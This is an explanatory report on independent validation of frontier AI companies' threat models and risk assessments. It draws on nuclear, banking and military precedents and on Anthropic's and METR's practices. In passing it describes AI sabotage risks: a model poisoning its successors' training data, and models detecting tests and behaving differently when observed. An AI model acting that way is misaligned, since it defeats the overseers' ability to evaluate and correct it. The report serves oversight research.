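# Independent validation of threat models and risk assessments for advanced AI

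## What validating a threat model and a risk assessment means

Companies that build advanced AI write down how their models could cause a catastrophe and how likely they think that is. In validation, people who did not write this reasoning check whether it covers every important route to harm, whether the argument is coherent, and whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and one designated officer normally make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic publishes its assessments every three to six months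 as Risk Reports, with some passages removed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

### The basic terms

Catastrophic risk covers the most severe harms AI could cause. Anthropic's examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A biological weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse would be one case.

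A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm with an AI system, by which steps, and what now prevents it. (In cybersecurity, "threat modelling" traditionally means listing the threats *to* a system.) *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, in which a moderately resourced criminal group plans ransomware attacks on small businesses and uses AI to harvest email addresses, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages. A lack of expertise and time limits such groups today. AI reduces the need for both at every step, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the threat models common among major developers include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

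A risk pathway is one route within a threat model by which a model's behaviour or use can lead to harm. Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage covered nine pathways. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. In one pathway, a model poisons the training data of its successors. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, lists all nine in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

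A risk assessment is a judgement, with supporting evidence, of how likely and how severe the harms in a threat model are, given the safeguards in place. In the sabotage report, Anthropic judged the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. Older industries often express risk as a number. Ziosi and colleagues recount that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

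AI companies seldom set numerical limits of that kind. They mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company's own rules call for stronger safeguards or further analysis. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Companies publish these rules in a frontier safety framework, a policy for finding, judging and limiting catastrophic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists twelve such frameworks, nearly all of which cover biological weapons and cyberattacks.

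A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Its top-level claim might be that a model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development. The safety case then sets out the test results, the assumptions, and the conditions under which the claim holds. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method always suits AI, because a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified.

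### Testing, compliance and validation

Outsiders do at least three jobs for AI companies, and the word "audit" can cover all of them.

One job is evaluating the model, which means measuring what it can do or tends to do, such as whether novices complete a laboratory protocol more often with its help than without. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability tests alone cannot measure risk. Risk also depends on who wants to cause harm, what access they have and what obstacles they face.

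Another kind of validation is checking that the company followed its own policy, for example whether it published the Risk Report on schedule and whether the board received it. Anthropic commissions a review of this kind about once a year. The review covers only procedure, not whether the company's conclusions were right.

Validation means checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic does this through external review of its Risk Reports, separately from its yearly compliance check. It asks reviewers whether a report contains enough information, how strong the reasoning is, where they disagree and what would reduce the risk further. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* similarly has separate headings for METR's evaluations, risk assessment exercises and reviews of developers' assessments.

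A company can do well on the first two counts and still be wrong about the risk. For example, it might run a biology test without error and follow every step of its policy, but the test might measure knowledge of textbook microbiology when the real obstacle to making a weapon is laboratory work. Neither the accurate score nor compliance with the policy would then show that the model is safe.

### What a validator looks for

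Most of the flaws that matter also occur in other kinds of argument. METR, which reviews a company's report claim by claim, has given real examples of several.

- Does the threat model leave out a pathway? Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 considered the danger that AI might automate AI research. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers objected that the argument missed a substantial acceleration of research before full automation.
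- Is the company right about what stops an attacker? The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from an industry body of frontier AI companies, describes tests built around a "bottleneck", a skill whose absence experts think holds attackers back. If they name wet-lab skill, the test asks whether the model can make up for the lack of it. A reassuring result is worth little if attackers have some other way round the bottleneck.
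- Does the evidence bear on the claim? In 2025 Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, and cited among other things how easily users could trick it into breaking its rules. METR replied that being easy to trick says almost nothing about being bad at hard tasks.
- Is the conclusion more confident than the evidence allows? Anthropic drew comfort from tests of whether Opus 4 had harmful tendencies. METR thought the company overstated how far it could rule out that the model recognised the tests as tests, which would make good behaviour in them less informative.
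- Which models does the conclusion cover? METR noted that the February 2026 report, and its own review, made claims only for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Neither applied to the later Claude Mythos Preview.
- Which facts can only the company confirm? An outsider with access to a finished model cannot see how the company trained it. METR therefore sends companies an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions to confirm in writing because the review depends on them. One item in 2025 was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning. If it had, clean-looking reasoning would prove much less.

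A flaw in a risk assessment does not always invalidate its conclusion. METR raised all of the 2025 objections above and still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because it thought Opus 4 was not capable enough to be a concern. A validation is therefore more useful if it explains which steps are weak and how much the conclusion depends on them than if it only gives a pass or fail.

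The question about later models also has no final answer, because AI systems keep changing after the review. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want reviewers to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows why validators put so much effort into missing pathways. All the figures here are invented.

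A developer estimates that attackers will try to cause some catastrophe with its model 10 times a year, with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt. That gives 0.01 expected events a year, or one a century. A validator then finds a pathway the developer left out, with 50 attempts a year at the same chance of success.

| Pathway | Attempts a year | Chance of success per attempt | Expected events a year |
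|---|---|---|---|
| In the developer's threat model | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Found by the validator | 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Both together | 60 | 0.1% | 0.06 |

The expected rate is now about one event every 17 years, or 0.06 a year. If the company had decided in advance to accept any rate below 0.02 a year, the omission would have led it to accept a risk above its own limit.

Better measurement would have changed the estimate much less than including the missing pathway. If the developer believed the true figure lay between 0.05% and 0.15%, rather than at exactly 0.1%, its estimate would run from 0.005 to 0.015 events a year. More testing could narrow that range, but if the range was right, testing could not shift the estimate by more than 0.005 in either direction. The missing pathway shifts it by 0.05, which is ten times as much. A developer that narrowed its range to between 0.009 and 0.011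 would look more rigorous, but its estimate would be just as wrong because it would still leave out the pathway.

Completeness doesn't always matter more. An omitted pathway with one attempt a year would have added 0.001, and the validator would have done better to question the 0.1%. Adding the two rows also assumes that the two sets of attempts are separate and that success is equally harmful in both. If the same attackers would switch from one route to the other, the total counts them twice.

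Real assessments rarely have numbers this clean. Ziosi and colleagues call comprehensiveness a central challenge in modelling AI risk, and historical data are thin or absent for rare, severe events. They also caution that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. Nobody can prove that a list of pathways is complete, but a validator can look for missing ones by starting from a different place than the developer did. Nuclear engineers, for example, trace an accident back to its possible causes and also follow an initial fault forward to its possible outcomes. Working in both directions can reveal routes that are easy to miss in one.

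### Confirming the developer's work, or starting again

Whether a reviewer finds the missing row in that table depends partly on what the company asked for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) divides outsiders' work into three functions it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment for accuracy, completeness and sound reasoning. An assessor can re-run the developer's tests, ideally with the same prompts and scoring, to catch coding errors and results that depend on small changes of wording. An assessor can also review the methodology, asking whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles, though a review on paper won't reveal mistakes made while the test was running. The broadest form is the holistic review, in which the assessor follows the whole argument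 from evidence to safety conclusion and looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. This is the closest of the Forum's categories to validation. But documents describe how safeguards should work, and without hands-on testing a reviewer may not learn how they perform under attack.

Robustness work tests the same safety claims with methods the assessor chooses. The assessor may use its own tasks and scoring, or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence than the same result from repeating one method, because different methods are less likely to share a mistake. Using a different method also costs more, and the Forum acknowledges that few people combine testing skill with deep knowledge of a field like biosecurity.

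Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or staff it lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the developer to use internally. This can improve an assessment a good deal, but the specialist has then helped write the assessment and would be poorly placed to validate it afterwards.

In the worked example, an assessor who re-ran the developer's tests would get 0.1% again and leave the total at 0.01. A holistic reviewer might notice the gap, since their job includes checking whether an assessment covers the relevant threat scenarios. An assessor who built a threat model from scratch would probably have the best chance of finding it, although they could miss it too.

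The Forum represents the companies being assessed, and it describes what its members do or are considering without setting a standard. It would give assessors only the minimum information necessary. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to non-public information and to be able to set their own criteria instead of checking the approach the company selected. This disagreement matters most for pathways the developer omitted, because a reviewer who sees only the material behind the listed pathways has little information with which to find others.

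### Who does the checking

Four kinds of reviewer do or could do this work, and people in the field dispute which count as independent. Internal reviewers are employees who did not write the assessment, such as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic shared that team's draft review of a 2026 sabotage report with METR (2026). Paid outside firms sell their reviews to the companies they examine, so they have a commercial reason to please them. Nonprofits can avoid that by raising money elsewhere. METR runs mainly on donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Government institutes are public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Security Management, *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*).

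## How banks, nuclear regulators and the military checked risk models before AI

Older industries faced many of the problems of validating risk assessments decades before AI companies did. Records from US nuclear regulation, US bank supervision and British military aviation show who checked the assessments, what they found and what changed afterwards.

### The Reactor Safety Study

By August 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission had begun an in-house study of the risk of nuclear power. Congress was due to reconsider the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, and the Commission wanted the study to inform its advice. Nobody had attempted such a calculation on this scale. According to a history from the American Nuclear Society, Stephen Hanauer, an official who came to support the idea, still wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

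No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, so the team could not estimate the rate of melts from past accidents. The lack of melts was also weak evidence that they were rare, because even in 1978 the largest commercial reactors had only about 300 reactor-years of experience between them (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). Zero melts in 300 reactor-years rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one melt per 100 reactor-years.

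The team therefore built its estimate from the individual failures that could lead to a reactor accident. It traced possible accidents through branching diagrams, gave each pump, valve or human action a probability of failure, and combined the probabilities. Some of the individual probabilities came from data and others from engineers' judgement.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the regulatory work, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. According to the press release, someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

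Before the study was published, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of regulation, Muntzing, read a draft and reported in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* "substantial agreement" with its conclusion that the risk was very low. Others sent in more than 1,800 pages of comments. Critics later objected both to the report's substance and to how its staff had handled those comments. Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible, wrote to the NRC about his own misgivings.

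### What the Lewis panel found

In July 1977 the NRC set up a panel of seven led by Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The NRC deliberately chose a mix of past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had taken no part in the argument. The members came from universities, national laboratories, the Environmental Protection Agency and the electricity industry's research institute.

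The panel was independent of the study but had ties to the regulator. The NRC chose the panel's members, and one of them, Robert Budnitz, took a senior research post at the NRC a month before the panel reported. The panel's findings were still quite critical of the study, and Lewis wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the work.

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) stated that its results were uncertain by a factor of 5. The most important finding of *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) was that this factor was too small. The review group was certain of this, but could not say what the right figure was or whether the risk estimate itself was too high or too low.

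One calculation shows how the study made its numbers seem more certain than they were. Control rods shut down the nuclear reaction, and the team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If rods always failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion times. But one fault can disable several rods, so the team also tried a model in which 1% of single-rod failures took out all three, which gave a chance of one in a million. The team then took the geometric mean of the two figures, which is the square root of their product.

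| Method | Chance that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| Rods fail independently | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 1% of single failures disable all the rods | 1 in 1 million |
| Geometric mean of the two, as in the study | 1 in 1 billion |
| Ordinary average of the two | About 1 in 2 million |

"The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the panel wrote. The study's answer was the midpoint between two figures on a logarithmic scale, but the lower figure was absurdly low and nobody had a reason to think that the truth lay midway between them. An ordinary average of the two is 500 times higher than the study's answer.

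The panel preferred an estimate based on experience. Testers in Germany had found one emergency shutdown system out of action, and the NRC's staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. Under reasonable assumptions about testing, that implied about 6 failures per 100,000 times the system was needed, four to five times the study's estimate. Where there was too little data for this, the panel advised giving only upper and lower bounds.

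The study's list of accident sequences was also incomplete. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no such list could be complete in a mathematical sense, but they wanted reasonable assurance that the omitted sequences added little risk. They were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people were negligible, as the study had concluded. The study team had also examined only two reactors in detail and extended its results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added.

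Some of the study's errors raised its estimate of the risk from nuclear power. For example, it made little allowance for operators improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The panel had no way to weigh such errors against the ones that lowered the estimate.

The panel also struggled to check the work. The report was nearly a foot thick, and anyone trying to follow a calculation had to go from the main text to one appendix and then another. Lewis and colleagues called the document "inscrutable" and considered this a major failing because it prevented other experts from verifying the calculations. The executive summary was easy to read, but they judged it a poor description of the report because it had a soothing tone, understated the consequences of accidents and gave too little emphasis to the uncertainty.

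The comment process had failed on both sides. The study's staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms. But anything written about reactor safety had also come to count as a peer comment, whether or not the writer had expertise or evidence, so the serious comments were hard to find. Some NRC staff had responded with what the panel described as, at worst, a "siege mentality".

The panel still thought the basic method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, dissented in a footnote. He doubted the method could ever show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

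The industry's research institute disputed the panel's agnosticism about the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the risk estimates were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than 4. If that was right, the study's conclusion about safety still held, even though its error bounds did not. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis made the narrower claim that the findings might be right, but there was no way to measure whether they were.

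### What the nuclear regulator did about it

The NRC replied in January 1979, a little over four months after the panel reported. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement together with the Commission's instructions to its staff. The Commission accepted the panel's findings and acted on them as follows:

- It withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, and stated that it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable.
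- It told staff to send the panel's report to everyone known to have received the study. In future, nobody was to distribute the study without the criticism attached.
- It barred staff from using the study's event probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. They could still use them to compare one design with another, if they took the criticisms into account.
- It ordered a search of past and pending licensing decisions for any that had relied on the study.
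- It gave staff until June 30, 1979 to write detailed procedures for using risk assessment.

Nobody had a better number, so the Commission restricted how people could use the discredited one and looked for decisions that might depend on it. An AI company could respond to a critical review similarly, by changing which decisions a risk assessment is allowed to support, even if it can't yet produce a sounder assessment.

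The NRC also built review into the study's successor, NUREG-1150, a set of risk assessments for five US nuclear plants. It expected NUREG-1150 to play a significant part in its policy on severe accidents, so it wanted outside experts to check the methods and conclusions. The NRC published a first draft in February 1987 and substantially changed both the analysis and the report after comments and peer review. It issued a second draft in 1989, and two more peer reviews followed.

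An appendix to the final report sets out the committees' main conclusions and the responses to them. In it, the NRC also states that it assessed other comment letters and made changes where it thought them appropriate. Readers can therefore see what the reviewers objected to and how the agency answered, which readers of the 1975 study often could not. One of the committees, led by Herbert Kouts, who had served on the Lewis panel, praised the openness to criticism.

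### Effective challenge in banks

The Lewis panel carried out one review and disbanded. US bank supervisors wanted model checks to be routine, because banks constantly use models to price investments, approve loans and decide how much capital to hold. In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data and assumptions into estimates. Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model.

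In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lists three conditions that challengers must meet.

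To give validators the right incentives, a bank should generally choose people who neither built nor use the model and who have no stake in whether it passes. It can strengthen those incentives by tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. The supervisors wanted banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes more than by reporting lines, and did not treat it as a goal in itself. Developers could do some of the validation themselves if an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks.

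Challengers also need competence, meaning the technical skill to analyze the model and familiarity with the business that uses it. The developer is an important source of information but can't be the only one.

The last condition is influence. Validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate problems, and their managers need enough standing to get those problems fixed. One practical test in the FDIC's text is whether the bank can point to cases in which a validation led it to change a model or how it used one. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until they are fixed.

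Validation itself has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the theory, assumptions and data behind the model and compare them with alternatives. They also change the inputs slightly, since a large swing in the result may mean that the model is unstable.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff check that the model still works as products, customers and markets change. They compare its estimates with those of other models, and they record how often users override it. Frequent overrides suggest that it needs rebuilding.
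- **Outcomes analysis.** Validators compare forecasts with what happened, using a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

For example, suppose a bank's model forecasts that trading losses will stay below $10 million on 99 days out of 100. The bank should then expect two or three larger losses in 250 trading days. If it has 12, the model is probably too optimistic. If most of the 12 fall within a few weeks, the model may also be missing something that causes large losses to cluster.

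Supervisors asked each bank to keep an inventory of its models, so that the records would outlast the people involved. The inventory was to list restrictions on each model's use, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expected the model to remain valid. Internal auditors were to check the validators' work, and anyone who had done validation work was to stay out of the overall audit.

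On April 17, 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change. The 2011 text called for a review of every model at least once a year, but the frequency may now vary with the model and its purpose. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

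Banks may have fallen short of the third condition under the old guidance. *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, describes senior executives who note warnings from their model risk teams but rarely act urgently unless a regulator steps in. The article is a journalist's account, not a survey, but it identifies a weakness that a well-designed process can hide, which is that validators may be independent, skilled and correct about the model without changing what the bank does.

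### The Nimrod safety case

The British military had an independent adviser on the safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, but still lost one to a hazard the safety case should have caught. On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that fuel had met a very hot ignition source in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and that the crew could not reach.

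Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, to identify catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. The Nimrod's safety case was prepared between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. According to the official account, the defence technology company QinetiQ served as independent adviser throughout.

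The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and the wider process for compiling safety cases. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that the accident had been avoidable. It attributed the loss to significant failures at the Ministry of Defence, BAE Systems and QinetiQ, and criticised ten people by name. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review found that the safety case had been the best opportunity to catch serious design flaws, which had lain dormant for years.

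The organisations also had a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod while work on the safety case was still under way. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". People preparing a safety case can improve it in time if they treat such an incident as evidence against their assumptions, but those who wrote the Nimrod safety case and their adviser missed that chance.

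Despite its title, QinetiQ did not provide effective challenge under the bank supervisors' test, which judges independence by actions and outcomes, because it failed to bring dangerous flaws to light. Haddon-Cave complained more broadly about "paper safety", a culture in which people produced safety documents without making the aircraft safer. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the review proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that were succinct, proportionate and easy to understand. Lewis had similarly complained 31 years earlier that nobody could follow the reactor study.

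The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations within seven weeks of its publication, as Haddon-Cave noted in a statement that December. They included a new independent authority for military airworthiness and a new approach to safety cases.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI validators have far less failure data than banks or reactor analysts. The reactor team had never seen a commercial core melt, but it could look up how often valves and pumps failed. A bank can compare yesterday's forecast with today's losses, and this outcomes analysis is the most objective part of its validation. AI validators mostly can't do the same, because nobody has comparable failure rates for the steps by which an AI model might help to cause a catastrophe. The Lewis panel's advice to give bounds, state what nobody knows, and avoid forcing a single number when data are thin applies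 better to AI.

AI also changes too quickly for reviews as slow as those of nuclear risk. The Lewis panel spent a year reviewing a report that was already almost two years old, and its findings still applied because the reactors had changed little. An AI company can release a more capable model within months, as Anthropic did after its February 2026 report. Bank supervisors have not solved this problem either. They left generative AI and AI agents out of their 2026 guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions a plan to ask the public for information about how banks use them.

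The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI model may affect the evidence about itself. METR warned in 2025 that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a valve behaves the same either way. Repeating the test would not remove the error, because the model could detect it every time. Validators therefore have to ask how the developer knows that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it, which the reactor panel did not have to ask about control rods.

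## The first promises of outside validation, 2023 to 2025

When AI companies first published safety frameworks, no supervisor was asking them for effective challenge. The companies themselves wrote the threat models, judged the risks and chose which outsiders could see the work. In October 2024 Anthropic added an expectation that outsiders would validate this work, but only the part about the theft of its models.

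### Frameworks that left the judgement to companies

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, in the spirit of an approach that METR had introduced. Other companies promised to publish safety frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, made the same promise but did not publish a framework.

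Stelling and colleagues found concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, which explain how a harm would come about, in only two of these frameworks, Meta's and xAI's. xAI broke the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. Most of the frameworks gave readers no list of pathways to check for omissions. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that it had not already listed.

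Anthropic's policy came to depend more on judgement. The 2023 version relied on tests chosen in advance. The October 2024 version instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

Under the new approach, the company had to make "a compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, and show that no threat model outside its tests carried substantial risk. A validator would ask for much the same thing, but the policy left the judgment to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. If they decided to release a model, they would inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes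 to the policy. The company promised to consult outside experts while it developed an assessment, but it could choose whether to consult them again before the final decision.

### What METR could not do

Some people assumed that existing outside evaluators were auditing the companies. While still part of the Alignment Research Center, METR had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. It had also worked with Anthropic on Claude. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024) that nobody should regard either exercise as an audit. She called them informal pilots or research collaborations.

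METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect a decision about whether to release a model. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

OpenAI had acknowledged the last problem in its GPT-4 documentation, which Barnes quotes. The testers received several early versions of the model but never the one that OpenAI released, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. Weakness in such areas had limited the earlier versions. The testers also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), which might have brought out more ability. OpenAI concluded that the testers would need to test the released version and fine-tune it before anyone could reliably judge its dangerous abilities.

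These were obstacles to testing GPT-4. Validating OpenAI's argument about risk would have taken still more access.

### The argument over whether anyone could do an audit

The day after Anthropic published its rewritten policy, people in the field were arguing online about whether a real audit was possible. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman (2024), who ran a public scorecard of AI companies, accepted that nobody could specify every safeguard in advance. But Stein-Perlman wrote that a policy built on arguments needs someone to check them, and that Anthropic's procedure amounted to little more than a decision by two executives. Stein-Perlman thought a more ambitious policy would include strong third-party auditing.

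An Anthropic employee replied that no third party could currently carry out such an audit, and cited METR's disclaimer. The employee wrote that outside audit looked, for now, like "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition". The company had promised to seek expert feedback and was funding new evaluators.

Another participant replied that METR had blamed secrecy and poor access in its disclaimer, and that Anthropic could change both by sharing models with METR before release, giving it better access and letting it publish its findings. Audits could cover security as well as dangerous abilities.

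Barnes then joined the discussion and agreed in part with each side. METR was short of staff, Barnes said, and could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice. It also didn't want to discourage competitors by appearing to be able to do all the work itself. But Barnes thought companies' limited willingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. Barnes said it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that nobody outside the companies could do anything useful.

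Barnes listed several things that would take less work than a full evaluation:

- reviewing a company's draft policy or its plan for testing
- going through a checklist of good testing practice with the company
- placing a METR employee inside the company to observe how it worked

Anthropic had said that its collaboration with METR required "significant science and engineering support". In a discussion of the post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone familiar with the work explained that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models just as the testers needed steady access to one. Both organisations were also growing quickly and kept changing their points of contact. The same person proposed a rule that once ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too.

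Barnes had an interest in the outcome, since METR was an obvious candidate to receive better access. Still, the GPT-4 case supports Barnes's account, because OpenAI decided which versions the testers saw and whether they could fine-tune them. The evidence for Anthropic's side is strongest on staffing, because a full audit of every major company would have needed more skilled people than METR had. That shortage was no obstacle to the smaller tasks on Barnes's list.

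METR soon described its work differently. In a 2025 appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that part of its role was to independently assess companies' arguments about the safety of their models. These arguments increasingly depended on details of how the companies trained the models, so METR needed to hire people who might otherwise work there, and had to compete with the companies on pay. It was then spending about $13 million a year.

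### A clause about stolen models

The October 2024 policy did mention outside validation once, in a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which Anthropic would need once a model crossed certain capability thresholds. ASL-3 consists of a Deployment Standard, meant to stop people from misusing a model that Anthropic offers to customers, and a Security Standard, meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief with the weights could run the model without any of Anthropic's safeguards.

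The clause appears only in the Security Standard, which requires Anthropic to develop plans for auditing its security programme and reporting the findings to management. Anthropic says it expects this to include "independent validation of threat modeling and risk assessment results". It also expects auditors to check a sample of the security controls and recognised experts to periodically attack its systems.

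The same policy calls for threat models of misuse and of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It does not mention independent validation of either.

| Risk | What Anthropic had to show | Independent validation expected? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | It had used recognised methods to map attackers, assets and routes of attack | Yes |
| Misuse of a deployed model | It had sufficiently mapped the ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the model | No |
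| A misaligned model | It had identified the most immediate risks and reduced them to acceptable levels | No |

Under this clause, a validator might check whether Anthropic had overlooked a route to the weights through one of its suppliers, but the clause did not assign anyone to check whether Anthropic had overlooked a way to build a weapon with Claude or a way for Claude to sabotage its own developers. The yearly review of procedure did not cover these questions either.

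Even for theft, the commitment was loose. Anthropic had to make plans and stated what it expected them to contain, but it did not define "independent", set a deadline, promise to publish the results or explain what would happen if a validator disagreed.

Participants in the 2024 discussion disagreed about how much this mattered. One found the new Security Standard too vague to mean much. Another pointed out that it was more specific than the 2023 version about which attackers the company had to stop and how it should check its threat model, though the guidance on auditing was still imprecise. The first participant came to think that companies should commit to a process when they can't yet know which safeguards will work best, but added that strong commitments of this kind need external auditing.

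Information security was probably the easiest place to start outside validation, because it already had audit firms and published standards, whereas nobody had an accepted method for auditing a threat model of AI-assisted bioterrorism.

### What Anthropic reported in May 2025

Anthropic first used the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what Anthropic did to meet the deployment and security parts of the standard.

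Anthropic's threat model for security began with a list of attackers. The company aimed to stop criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers, ordinary insiders and broad state-sponsored attacks not aimed specifically at it. It left out state hackers who target it directly, other attackers of similar skill, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it excluded the most capable outside attackers because further testing should confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. This is an assumption about the model, so a validator could ask to see the tests.

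In October 2024, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The version that took effect on May 14, 2025 also excludes any insider who has access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them. These employees may be the best placed to steal a model. Anthropic did not state in its May report whether an outside partner had reviewed this choice.

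The company then considered six routes of attack:

- compromising employees' laptops, phones and other devices
- tampering with software or services that Anthropic gets from suppliers
- breaking into offices or coercing staff
- attacking servers and services that it runs in the cloud
- turning limited access into greater access
- getting the weights or other sensitive data out

Anthropic developed the threat models with its own staff and then consulted outside partners "to validate comprehensive coverage". This part of the report comes closest to fulfilling the clause, since it concerns whether the company had missed a pathway. Teams also simulated attacks to find weaknesses the analysis had overlooked.

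Anthropic reported that third parties had audited an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. The company had a process for sorting, investigating and fixing the problems auditors found, and it planned to keep asking outsiders to review its risk assessments. It had also introduced more than 100 new security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks.

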